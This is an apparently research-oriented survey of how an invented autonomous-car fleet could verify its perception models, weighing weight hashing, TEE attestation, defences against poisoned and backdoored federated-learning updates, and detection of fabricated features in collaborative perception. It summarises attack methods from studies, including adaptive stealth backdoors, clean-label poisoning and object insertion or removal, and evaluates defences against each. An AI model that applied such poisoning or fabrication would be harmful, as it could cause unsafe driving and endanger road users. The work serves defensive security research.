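Power measurement probably won't work for the fleet's main detector. Paul and Zuzak assumed a device that runs nothing else, whereas a driving computer runs many programs at once. Each template applies to only one device and one model, so the invented maker would have to record 10,000 templates for version 2 and another 10,000 for version 3. The method also cannot distinguish an attack from a failing component or a temperature change. It could be useful for a small ECU that runs only a compact intrusion detector.

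### Checking inside a trusted execution environment

A TEE addresses malware that fakes the result of a check. Running the whole model inside one would be simplest, but phone-type processors often reserve only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory. In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that running language models entirely in the TEE on such a processor took roughly six to seven times as long as normal use.

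AttestLLM runs the model outside the TEE and brings in a few layers at a time for checking. Before release, the developer adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer turns certain stored inputs into a secret string of bits, called a watermark. While the model generates text, a timer in the TEE regularly starts a check. The TEE picks layers at random, copies them in, feeds them the stored inputs and reads out the watermark. If an attacker has altered $t$ of $n$ layers and each check covers $k$, the chance of escaping $r$ checks is

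$$P = \left(\binom{n-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)^{r}.$$

If four of a model's 36 layers are altered, a check of four random layers misses the change 61% of the time, and ten such checks all miss it 0.7% of the time. With $n = 100$, $t = 1$ and $k = 5$, the formula gives the 95% miss rate in the example with weight blocks.

AttestLLM is designed to stop people from running unauthorised models on a manufacturer's device, not to detect a flipped bit. In the tests, retrained layers failed the check, but a watermark could well survive a change to a single weight. The design also assumes that the operating system will report changes to the model's memory. Malware in the operating system would break that assumption, and Rowhammer changes memory without any write operation to report.

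The table compares the methods. The figures for hashing are calculations for the 500-megabyte detector, and the rest are test results.

| Method | Access needed | Changes detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hashing | All weights in memory, and a trusted reference | Any change present during the check | 0.2–0.4 seconds of processor time |
| Sampled hashing | Same as full hashing | One altered block in 100: 95.4% within 60 checks | A twentieth of full hashing per check |
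| Sensitive samples (He and colleagues) | The weights during design, then only the model's answers | Altered stop-sign recognition: 88% with one image, nearly 100% with two | One extra run per image, and new images for every version |
| Power measurement (Paul and Zuzak) | A sensor on the power supply | All 1,200 altered models with five runs | Five runs per check, and 500 recordings per device and model |
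| Watermarks in a TEE (Zhang and colleagues) | The weights before release, and a TEE that can read them later | All the retrained layers that the TEE checked | 8–9% more time and about 7% more energy |

For the invented fleet, the best choice is probably to hash the full model after loading, then have a TEE hash random blocks of it during the drive. The fleet doesn't need a watermark, because the maker knows exactly which weights each car should have. ECC would repair most accidental bit flips between checks, and running a few sensitive samples through the model each minute would catch some code changes that a hash of the weights misses.

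### Proving the result to someone else

These checks inform the car itself. Remote attestation is meant to give the maker or a roadside server evidence that malware in the car could not have forged. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) divides it into a challenge, a measurement, a signed report and a comparison. The challenge is a fresh random number from the maker, and the measurement is the hash of the detector. The car must keep the signing key out of reach of its other software. Finally, the maker compares the hash with that of the engine it signed for this type of computer.

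To save time, many systems measure at regular intervals instead of waiting for a challenge, and they timestamp each report. The recipient then has to decide how old a report may be.

Attestation can threaten drivers' privacy. If a car signs every report with the same key, the operators of roadside servers can combine the reports into a record of its journeys. A report that names the software version could also help attackers find cars with a known flaw. One solution is for the maker to check the detailed report and give the car a short-lived pass under a changing pseudonym. The operators then learn only that a request for help came from an approved car. The maker still learns a lot about the car, so it should limit how long it keeps the reports.

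A report also describes only the moment of measurement. Malware can arrive a second later, or restore the genuine weights for the measurement and then swap them out again. A proof of execution goes further by tying a particular output to the code that produced it. Earlier versions require the code to run without interruption, which is dangerous on a computer that must also respond to a brake pedal. Joia Neto and colleagues built a system that allows interruptions and detects whether other software interfered during them. It runs on a microcontroller with perhaps tens of kilobytes of memory, so it could protect a sensor reading but not a large detector.

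### When evidence arrives too late

A moving vehicle can reach a junction before attestation finishes. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues studied this problem in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (October 2026), using an emergency vehicle that requests right of way at a traffic light. They simulated the vehicle and the junction but used real security hardware: a microcontroller as the vehicle's radio unit and a Linux computer with a security chip as the roadside unit. The attestation covered the roadside unit's software, not a neural network in the vehicle.

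A request at time $t_r$, from a vehicle at distance $d$ and speed $v$, leaves at most $D = d/v$ seconds for a decision. If the system last measured the roadside unit at time $t_a$ and decides at time $t_d$, two margins must not be negative:

$$M_R = D - (t_d - t_r), \qquad M_F = F_{\max} - (t_d - t_a).$$

$M_R$ is the time left for the vehicle to use the answer. $M_F$ shows whether the evidence is younger than the limit $F_{\max}$. Nikou and colleagues distinguish four outcomes instead of the ordinary yes or no: permit, deny because the integrity check failed, deny because the evidence is stale, and deny because the decision came too late.

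In 50 trials without heavy network traffic, a decision took 0.42 seconds on average, and 95% of decisions took no more than 0.56 seconds. Requesting the attestation result took only about 0.03 seconds of that average. The age of the evidence mattered more. The roadside unit renewed it every two seconds, and its settings allowed gaps of up to ten seconds. The table shows how far from the junction the vehicle must make its request for at least 95% of decisions to meet both conditions.

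| Age of the evidence at the request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just renewed | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
| 2 seconds | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 10 seconds | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

Of 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, 46 met the conditions with renewal every two seconds and 24 with renewal every ten seconds. When decisions were five times slower and renewal was every two seconds, 27 met them. An operator can shorten the renewal interval in the settings, which is much easier than replacing slow hardware.

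These results depend partly on Nikou and colleagues' decision to set $F_{\max}$, the maximum age of evidence, equal to $D$, the time the vehicle had left. Under this rule, every late decision also counts as stale, so the "too late" outcome cannot occur. With a fixed limit of ten seconds, they would have accepted many of the cases they rejected. The distances are also optimistic because $D$ leaves no time for the traffic light to change.

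In this small pilot experiment, heavy network traffic raised the average decision time by 27%, based on only seven trials. On the real hardware, the system correctly refused an unregistered vehicle unit and detected a modified file on the roadside unit. However, the program that judged the roadside unit ran on the same computer, so an attacker who had taken over that computer could have ignored the verdict. Nikou and colleagues recommend moving the judgement to a separate machine or to the traffic-light controller.

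By the same reasoning, a car in the invented fleet approaching the junction at 50 km/h may need the server's attestation result about 36 metres before it relies on the server's object detections. The car could instead request the result well in advance and use its own detector until the result arrives.

### When a check fails in motion

AttestLLM resets the device after a failed check. That is reasonable for a phone, but in a car travelling at 30 m/s, a two-second reset of the detector would leave the car without it for 60 metres. Continuing as normal is also unsafe, because the altered block may be the one that matters for detecting pedestrians, so the car needs a fallback it can start immediately.

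The safest fallback is a second, independently checked copy of the detector on a separate computer. A car with only one computer could keep a smaller emergency detector in protected memory. Once the fallback is running, the car can replace the damaged weights with a fresh copy from storage, verify the maker's signature and check the weights again. If the new copy stays intact, the cause may have been a single memory fault. If the same block fails again, the memory may be defective or malware may still be active, and the car should not return to normal driving.

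If there is no working fallback, a driver-assistance system should warn the driver and slow the car gently while the driver takes over. A driverless car should slow down, increase its distance from other vehicles and stop in a safe place. Stopping at once in a motorway lane could be more dangerous than driving for a few more seconds with a detector that is probably almost intact.

The response should also depend on why the check failed. A wrong hash is evidence that the weights have changed. A stale or late report may only mean that the car is in a tunnel or the network is busy, so the car should stop relying on the remote machine and continue with its own detector. Because connections can fail in this way, the car's check on its own weights should never depend on a radio connection.

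False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. If each of the 10,000 cars drives for an hour a day and checks its weights every second, the fleet performs 36 million checks a day. One false alarm per million checks would then cause 36 unnecessary emergency responses a day. A hash comparison produces almost no false alarms unless the hardware is faulty, but statistical methods such as power measurement could easily exceed that rate. An attacker who learns to make the checks fail could also use the safety response to stop many cars at once. The car should therefore run a second check while the fallback is running, and stop only if both checks fail.

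## Accepting training updates from other vehicles

The memory checks in a car work because the maker knows exactly which weights the car should hold. If the fleet helps train version 3 of the detector, each participating car changes the weights using images that the maker never sees, and the maker has to decide which changes to accept.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard way to combine the cars' work. In the invented fleet, one round could go like this:

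1. The server picks 500 of the 10,000 cars at random and sends them the current weights, at first those of version 2.
2. Each car trains the model on its own images. The labels might come from an annotation program or from the driver's feedback. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on those images.
3. Each car returns its new weights over an authenticated connection and keeps the images.
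4. The server averages the returned weights and starts the next round from the result.

If $S_t$ is the group of cars in round $t$, and car $k$ returns the weights $w_k$ after training on $n_k$ images, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

When the server averages the cars' updates, a car that trained on more images has more influence. Suppose three cars return 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60 for one model weight after training on 100, 100 and 800 images. The weighted average is 0.584, with the third car having 80% of the influence. The server cannot count the images, so a dishonest car could overstate how many it used. For this reason, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives every car equal influence, which would make the average 0.547.

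### Data centres and cars

Federated learning between company data centres is already in production. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system that trains driving models on data from several countries whose laws restrict the export of sensor data. The system has two participants, each with a very large dataset, and a server in Japan. NVIDIA reports more than a year of production use and a dozen released models, most of which perform at least as well as models trained on local data alone.

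This system passes the weights from one participant to the next instead of averaging them, so the server never has a group of updates it could compare to find a harmful one. Its security has to come from controlling access to the data centres and testing the model.

Training on the cars themselves is still a research subject. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, a project with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact, ran from January 2023 to March 2026. It aimed to establish what computers and development process such training would need, and describes central training as typical today. Vinnova's *Continuous, Active Federated Learning for Data Streams*, which runs until May 2027, studies how cars could learn from live camera data without storing it. RISE's *DART*, a project with Zenseact and NVIDIA, trains models across organisations rather than individual cars.

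A carmaker faces different attackers when training updates come from cars than when they come from organisations. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that breaking into several well-guarded organisations at once is extremely difficult. Cars are easier targets because they sit in their owners' garages and run identical software.

### Why a genuine car can send a harmful update

A car's credentials prove who sent an update but not how the sender produced it. Liu and Papadimitratos consider a scenario in which an attacker may enrol a car with valid credentials from the start, or malware may take over an honest car later. Either car can sign its updates correctly.

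The attacker can poison the training data, for example by labelling uneven roads as smooth, and then run the normal training program. The attacker can also alter the trained weights before the car sends them, which takes more skill but gives more control.

Attackers may also have different aims. General degradation makes the model worse on most inputs, a targeted attack makes it confuse particular classes, and a backdoor makes it fail only when a trigger is present. Mouri and colleagues consider general degradation the more severe threat because it can severely damage the whole model. For a carmaker that tests every release, a backdoor is probably the greater threat, since an ordinary accuracy test would reveal general degradation but could miss a backdoor.

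Liu and Papadimitratos measured the effect of a targeted attack on a road-surface classifier. They simulated 100 cars, 30 of them malicious, and selected 20 for each of 60 rounds. The malicious cars relabelled one hazardous class as a harmless one. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18, with plain averaging.

| True class and false label | Hazard recognised, before → after attack | Hazard mistaken for the harmless class | Overall accuracy |
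|---|---|---|---|
| Water, labelled as dry | 72.3% → 44.9% | 5.8% → 30.9% | 85.3% → 72.8% |
| Gravel, labelled as asphalt | 82.2% → 35.5% | 3.1% → 44.1% | 80.4% → 70.2% |
| Severely uneven, labelled as smooth | 67.9% → 46.7% | 9.9% → 50.3% | 74.7% → 69.1% |

In the last case, overall accuracy fell by only 5.5 percentage points, yet the model now classified half of all severely uneven roads as smooth. The images came from real vehicle cameras, but the training ran on a data-centre computer.

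### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot move far. Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, compared many such rules, including three well-known ones:

- The median takes the middle value for each weight. It assumes that fewer than half of the participating cars are malicious.
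- The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. It assumes that there are no more attackers than values removed at each end.
- Krum selects a single car's update, the one closest to its neighbours. With $n$ updates and at most $f$ attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest others and keeps the update with the smallest total. It requires $n > 2f+2$.

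All three work best when honest updates are similar. Suppose nine honest cars send an update of 1 for some weight and an attacker sends −50. The mean is −4.1, but the median is still 1. Now suppose seven honest cars send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, while three attackers all send 0.6. The median falls to 0.7, although the honest average is still 1.

| Rule | One attacker at −50 | Three attackers at 0.6 |
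|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.1 | 0.88 |
| Trimmed mean (removing one value, then three, at each end) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Median | 1 | 0.7 |
| Krum (set for one attacker, then three) | 1 | 0.6 |

In the second case, every robust rule ends up further from 1 than the plain mean. The attackers' identical updates cluster near one end of the honest range and pull the rules towards it. A filter cannot reject 0.6 as extreme, because an honest car also sent that value.

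Honest updates vary widely in a real fleet, since some cars drive in snow and others never do. This variation makes malicious updates harder to detect. A stricter filter would let fewer of them through, but it could also exclude the few honest cars whose models have learned to recognise snow-covered signs.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* proposes excluding updates that deviate strongly from the majority, and names the need for an honest majority as the remaining risk. The cars picked in each round need an honest majority, not just the fleet as a whole. If 30 of 100 cars are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, attackers make up at least half of the group in about 3% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 60 rounds is about 85%. Larger groups make this much less likely. If 30% of the invented fleet's 10,000 cars were malicious, they would practically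 never make up half of a random group of 500.

### Good test results and adaptive attackers

Mia and Amini tested 14 aggregation rules, including plain averaging, against seven attacks. Twenty simulated cars, five of them malicious, trained a classifier for red, yellow and green traffic lights over 200 rounds. Five of the robust rules never lost more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The median and the trimmed mean lost at most about 1.2 points, while Krum's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 84.3% under an attack designed against it.

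The test behind these results was not very demanding, since plain averaging also kept about 98% accuracy or more under six of the seven attacks. It failed only against a backdoor attack in which the malicious cars enlarged their updates to outweigh the others, which cut its accuracy from 99.7% to 51.3%. Overall accuracy also does not show whether the backdoor worked under the rules that scored well.

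*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports even larger differences for driving agents that learn by trial and error. Its defence avoided collisions in 100% of cases under every attack tested, compared with only 10–15% for some earlier defences. But this result depended on the settings. Under one attack, changing a single parameter from 10 to 1,000 reduced the rate to 18.5%.

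Attackers who adapt to the defence do much better. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker uses the combined model from each round to estimate whether the last malicious update had an effect. If the update seems to have been filtered out, the attacker keeps the next one closer to the honest updates, and otherwise moves it further away. Adapting in this way raised the success rate by 47.07% on average against nine robust rules on two datasets.

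Mouri and colleagues dropped another common assumption, that attackers have to coordinate. In their attack, each compromised device works out its own harmful update from its local data and the models it has received. The attack got past eight defences on six datasets. It aims to degrade the model's general performance, so a release test should catch the worst results, whereas the backdoor in *Stealth by Conformity* is designed to keep normal accuracy high.

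Neither study used vehicle data, but their attacks exploit variation among honest updates, which also occurs in vehicle fleets. The claims for robust aggregation therefore hold mainly for the attacks it was tested against. The rules are still worth using because they stop crude attacks with little computation, but a carmaker shouldn't assume that an update is safe because it passes them.

Mouri and colleagues found one helpful defence, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and gives more influence to vehicle updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. They object that federated learning is supposed to work without any data on the server, but this matters little for a carmaker, which already owns test vehicles and labelled images.

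### Excluding cars and repairing the model

Filtering updates separately in each round lets a malicious car try again in the next. Liu and Papadimitratos's proposed defence, FedTrident, therefore keeps a rating for each car. It finds the output classes where the updates are largest and most inconsistent, then uses the weights connected to those classes to divide the updates into two groups. It treats the denser group as poisoned.

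Each car starts with a rating of 0.8. A clean update raises it by 0.05, while consecutive suspicious updates lower it by 0.15, 0.30 and then 0.45, so the third brings the rating to zero and excludes the car. The server then subtracts the car's past contributions from the model. This only approximately repairs the model, because honest cars have meanwhile trained from the poisoned weights.

Liu and Papadimitratos report that FedTrident restored performance to about what it was without an attack. But they designed it for attacks that relabel training data, which leave a recognisable trace in the output layer. An attacker who edits the weights directly could try to avoid leaving that trace.

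An earlier defence by the same researchers, presented in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (2025), also reports excluded cars to the authority that issued their credentials. The authority can then revoke those credentials. A false alarm could leave an honest car unable to send trusted messages of any kind, so the maker should investigate before requesting revocation.

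### Learning without a central server

Cars can also exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each car averages the models it receives with its own, so what one car learns spreads from neighbour to neighbour. This works without a connection to the maker, but no server receives all the updates.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested this on intrusion detection. Cars regularly broadcast safety messages with their position and speed, and the model had to recognise malicious ones from a sender flooding the network. The data came from VeReMi Extension, a public set of simulated traffic messages, and covered 100 cars, 94 of which had training data.

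Average accuracy was 68% when each car learned alone and 80% when the cars shared models. The researchers then reversed all the training labels on some of the cars. They chose the cars that learned best on their own, which a real attacker might not be able to identify. Accuracy fell to 74% with 25 poisoned cars, 66% with 47, and 53% with 70, which is barely better than guessing. Jamming the radio links did less harm. Even when no car could receive a model, accuracy fell only to the 68% that the cars achieved alone.

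*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), a second study with the same data, tested a backdoor triggered by a particular position in the message. About 90% of malicious messages with the trigger passed as harmless when 70 cars were poisoned, compared with an average of just over 20% when ten were. For a car that learned alone, the rate could reach about 90% after an attacker had poisoned less than a tenth of its data. Demir and colleagues conclude that sharing makes the cars substantially more resilient.

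That conclusion depends on the attacker's goal. Sharing makes it harder to fool one chosen car by poisoning only that car's data, but it also spread the backdoor to cars the attacker had never touched. If the ten poisoned cars had learned alone and the backdoor nearly always worked on them, its average success rate across the fleet would have been only about 10%, because the other cars would have been almost unaffected. With sharing, the average was about 20%.

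A third study using messages from VeReMi Extension shows that training data can be harmful even when its labels are correct. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) kept the labels but changed the measurements in 10% of the harmless messages on each attacked car to resemble extreme malicious ones. The model learned to accept such patterns. As more cars were attacked, the attack succeeded more often, while accuracy on normal messages stayed nearly constant.

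The defence finds suspicious measurements labelled as harmless and corrects the labels, which kept the attack's success low. However, it runs on each car before training, so malware that controls the car's software could skip it. It therefore protects only against attackers who can alter the data but not the program.

Direct exchange also conflicts with the signing process, because each car ends up with its own mixture of weights that nobody has tested or signed. The file integrity guarantee therefore fails even when no car sends malicious updates. A carmaker could let such a model raise additional warnings, but it shouldn't replace a signed detector.

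### Poisoned predictions of the future

A world model predicts how a traffic scene will develop if the car takes certain actions, and a planner uses the predictions to choose a path. *FedWM-Guard* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) describes how compromised cars could poison such a model during federated learning. The poisoned model still predicts the next moment correctly, but its errors grow over several steps. For example, a cyclist might gradually vanish from the prediction, and the planner would then choose a path through the place where the cyclist will be.

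Ordinary tests of short-term accuracy would miss this. Several attackers could also split one harmful change into parts that each look normal. The proposed defence tests every update on hidden scenarios and compares its long-term predictions with those of a trusted model. It then tests the combined model on the same scenarios before accepting the round, because a split attack may show up only after the updates are combined.

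On the road, the defence proposed in *FedWM-Guard* also compares the model's earlier predictions with what the sensors later recorded. This check covers only the action the car took. If the model wrongly predicts a collision on a safe path, the car avoids that path and the check misses the error. The paper includes a plan for simulated tests but no results, so both the attack and the defence remain untested.

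### Hiding updates and inspecting them

All these filters need access to individual updates, but an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, which for a car might include where it drives. Secure aggregation prevents this by ensuring that the server can recover only the sum of the updates. In one common form, each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

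Suppose cars A, B and C have updates of 1, 1 and −50. A and B share the number 30, B and C share 12, and A and C share 5.

- A sends 1 + 30 + 5 = 36.
- B sends 1 − 30 + 12 = −17.
- C sends −50 − 12 − 5 = −67.

The server adds these up and gets −48, the correct sum, because the random numbers cancel out. The total shows that something is wrong but not that C caused it. The server also cannot compute the median, because it does not have the separate values.

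Multiparty computation lets several servers jointly apply a robust rule without any of them seeing an update in full. Each server receives only an unreadable share of every update, though the privacy protection fails if too many servers collude. Mia and Amini tried this with the rule that uses a trusted dataset and found that training took longer to reach good accuracy. More elaborate checks are harder to run this way, and Liu and Papadimitratos list the conflict between secure aggregation and their scenario tests as an open question.

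The maker could also compromise by applying secure aggregation to groups of, say, 20 cars and testing each group's combined update. It could then discard a harmful group update without seeing any individual car's update. But it would lose the honest cars' contributions to that update, and to find the car responsible it would need to track which cars repeatedly appear in harmful groups. Hiding individual updates also doesn't protect against the feedback attack in *Stealth by Conformity*, which needs only the combined model.

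### Proving that the training code ran

Instead of judging updates by their content, a server can ask for proof that each car produced its update correctly. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, built such a system, called SLAPP, for small devices with a TEE. It works in three stages:

1. The device proves that its training dataset starts out empty.
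2. Each time it adds a reading, it proves that the approved sensor program produced that reading. The TEE keeps a hash of the dataset, so later tampering shows.
3. The device trains on this dataset with the starting weights and settings that the server requested. The TEE signs a hash that covers the program, the request and the resulting weights.

The server accepts the weights only if the signature matches the expected program. The training data stays on the device. In tests, the system detected a tampered dataset and weights that an attacker had altered after training. Unlike robust aggregation, this method doesn't need an honest majority of devices, because the server checks each device separately.

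The prototype, a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory, was much smaller than a driving computer. It trained a network with a single layer of eight neurons on 120 hourly readings from an electricity meter. In a timing test, the proof added about 0.6 seconds to 23 seconds of training. A camera model needs a graphics processor and thousands of images, so this test can't tell us how much time the proof would add there. The basic version also blocks all interruptions, so a car could perhaps use it only while parked.

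Even a perfect proof would not show that the data was accurate. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude physical manipulation from their claims. If someone puts a screen showing an empty road in front of a camera, the approved program records the false scene and the proof is still valid. Labels are another weakness in cars. If drivers report whether a road was smooth, a dishonest driver can give the wrong answer every time, and the approved training program will train on those answers. The researchers suggest combining their proofs with robust aggregation to limit such attacks.

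### An acceptance procedure for version 3

No filter or proof can guarantee that the combined model is harmless, so the hypothetical maker should treat it as an untested new release. The cars that train candidates keep driving with signed version 2 until the maker approves a replacement.

1. Limit each car's influence. The server accepts one fresh, authenticated update per selected car, gives all cars equal weight and shrinks any update above a fixed size. This stops attackers from winning by sheer size, as they did against plain averaging in the traffic-light test.
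2. Screen the updates. The server applies a robust rule and compares the updates with one that it computed from the maker's own data. Where the cars' hardware allows it, the server also requires a proof of training. Staff look at a sample of the rejected updates, since some may come from honest cars with rare and valuable data.
3. Test the combined model after every round. The test scenarios stay secret and include each dangerous confusion, such as water with dry road. If the model fails, the server discards the round and returns to the previous weights.
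4. Stop training and fix the weights of the candidate. It then goes through the same regression cases, flip limits and renewed proofs as any other version. The maker compiles it for both onboard computers, tests both engines and signs the files that passed.
5. Keep the records. The maker stores the weights from regular points in the training and a list of which cars contributed to each round.

Step 3 should compare against signed version 2 as well as the previous round. FedTrident's optional check discards a round if recognition of the attacked class falls by more than 10 percentage points from the round before. An attacker who lowered recognition by five points in each of six rounds would cause a 30-point loss without triggering the check.

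*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) tests updates on held-out data and rejects those that make the results worse. With 20% of the selected devices malicious, the resulting model still detected 84% of intrusions. The data was entirely synthetic, so this is weak evidence for real cars.

A backdoor can still pass all five steps if no test contains its trigger, but the maker can then use the records to limit the damage. If it learns that a group of cars was compromised from round 40 onwards, it can return to the weights from round 39 and train again without those cars. This takes longer than subtracting their contributions, but it also removes the effect that the poisoned weights had on the other cars' training.

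## Using sensor features computed by other vehicles

In collaborative perception, cars combine each other's sensor data on the road, so false data from a neighbouring car can change how a car drives within a tenth of a second. A poisoned training update takes longer because it must first get through many rounds of training and a release test. False sensor data can make a car brake for a vehicle that does not exist, even if the car correctly runs the exact weights its maker signed.

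### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Cars can combine their data at three stages. In early fusion they exchange raw measurements, such as the points where a lidar's laser pulses bounced off objects. Other cars can use these points easily because the format is fairly universal, but the volume of data is large. In late fusion each car runs its own detector and sends only a list of objects with their positions and sizes. These messages are small, and the standards bodies SAE and ETSI have defined formats for them.

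Intermediate fusion lies between the two. Each car runs the first part of a network and sends the resulting features. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, set out the steps, which look like this when car A receives help from cars B and C:

1. Each car's encoder turns its lidar scan into a feature map, a grid laid over the surroundings as seen from above. In their system the grid has 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers in each.
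2. B and C send their maps to A.
3. A shifts and rotates the maps so that they line up with its own.
4. A fuses the three maps into one, for example by averaging them cell by cell.
5. A's decoder turns the fused map into a list of objects.

With $O$ for a car's sensor data, $E$ for the encoder, $T$ for the alignment and $D$ for the decoder, A's list of objects is

$$Y_A = D\big(\text{fuse}(E(O_A),\; T_B(E(O_B)),\; T_C(E(O_C)))\big).$$

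This is a single network executed on three cars. Each car runs the first layers, and only A runs the last layers. A does not control B's or C's computer. The maps are also fairly large. At 16 bits per number and ten maps a second, each sender would transmit about 42 megabits per second before compression.

Averaging lets every sender influence what A detects. Suppose one number in each cell indicates the presence of a vehicle. A and B both detect a real van and have 0.8 and 0.7 in its cell. If C sends −1.5, the average is zero and the van disappears, although two of the three cars detected it. In late fusion, C could only leave the van off its own list, and A would still have it on the other two.

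### What signatures and attestation leave open

A can use the signature on C's feature map to verify which car sent it. Remote attestation can also show that C was running the approved encoder when C last measured its software. Neither shows that the encoder's input was accurate. An attacker who controls C can alter the feature map before C signs it. Even if a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the encoder and the signing key, the attacker can still feed the encoder false sensor data, or aim a laser at the lidar to create echoes from objects that aren't there.

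Trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attestation make attacks harder, because tampering with a sensor takes more effort than editing numbers in software. But a TEE needs dedicated hardware, and attestation adds a delay that may be too long for messages that are useful for only 100 milliseconds.

### The first realistic attacks

The first attack on shared features, published in 2021, filled the victim's view with dozens of false objects, which made it easy to notice. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), presented at USENIX Security in 2024, introduced attacks precise and fast enough for real traffic. In its threat model, the attacker fully controls one participating car, and therefore has a copy of the shared network, but cannot break into the other cars or forge their messages. The attacker inserts or removes a single object at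 a chosen place, and prepares each false message one lidar cycle ahead so that it arrives on time.

The simulated tests used 300 scenarios for inserting a vehicle and 300 for removing one, with three to five connected cars in each. The target was always within 30 metres of the victim.

| Type of fusion | What each car sends | False vehicle inserted | Real vehicle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
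| Intermediate | Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for inserting a vehicle was lenient, because any overlap between a detected object and the chosen place counted as success. The results in the last column are more informative. They show that hiding a real vehicle was almost trivial with intermediate fusion, while with late fusion one honest vehicle observing it was nearly always enough to keep it visible.

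For a more realistic test, the researchers recorded eight scenarios with three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and replayed the recordings with false data added. In one scenario, a car was turning right at a green light, and with intermediate fusion the attack placed an obstacle in front of it in 92% of frames. In another, a car was pulling out of a parking space, and the attack hid an approaching vehicle for the first 45 of 50 frames. Baidu's Apollo driving software then reported a collision. No real car crashed, and the cars were not production models with a commercial sharing service.

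### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues built a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) on physical facts, such as that two solid objects can't occupy the same place and that a laser pulse can't pass through a van. Each car divides the ground around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and sends this map, of about 10 kilobytes, alongside its other data. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another marks as occupied. It then compares the merged map with the final list of detected objects. A detected vehicle on free ground suggests an insertion, and an occupied patch with no detected vehicle suggests a removal.

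The study's main result is that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The detailed results show lower detection rates of 81–84% for each of the study's own attacks, with false-positive rates from 2% to 5.6%. The check took 92 milliseconds, slightly less than one lidar cycle. In the Mcity recordings, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

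CAD needs at least one honest car that can see the disputed place. This was rarely a problem in the simulations, where honest cars' maps together covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. The attacker can also send a false map, but this only helps where no honest car's map contradicts it. Most false alarms concerned objects more than 60 metres from any honest car. CAD was less reliable for small objects, with a false-positive rate about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles. Timing errors also made detection worse, and with simulated delays CAD detected about 60% of insertions and 40% of removals.

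### Attacks judged by how the car drives

A false detection doesn't always affect how a car drives. The car may ignore a nonexistent vehicle three lanes away, and its tracking software may discard an object that appears for a single frame. By 2026, researchers had begun to measure how attacked cars behave.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that shifts a real vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame, over three frames, without adding or removing objects. Suppose a van is driving alongside the victim, 3 metres to the left. If the van seems to move 0.2 metres closer between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the tracking software calculates a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. A two-second forecast would then show the van cutting in, and the victim would brake on a clear road. Shifting the apparent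 position the other way makes a real obstacle seem to be out of the victim's path.

The researchers first applied the attack to recorded traffic and counted how often the predicted distance between the two vehicles fell below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19–50% of cases on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, but in only 7–11% on V2X-Real, which comes from real vehicles. They then let a simulated car react. It braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs, losing an average of 11.7 km/h. In 4 of 10 runs with a real obstacle, it braked late, which cut the time left before a collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. The results show that an error too small to look like an attack can change how a car drives, but the samples were small, the software was academic, and the V2X-Real figures suggest that the attack is considerably harder outside a simulator.

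With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, the older defences detected few of these attacks. CAD detected 5–13%, because the shifted van still overlaps most of the real one. Two defences that compare whole feature maps detected 4–9%, about the rate expected by chance. The attack changes less than 0.3% of the map, which is too little to stand out in a comparison of the whole.

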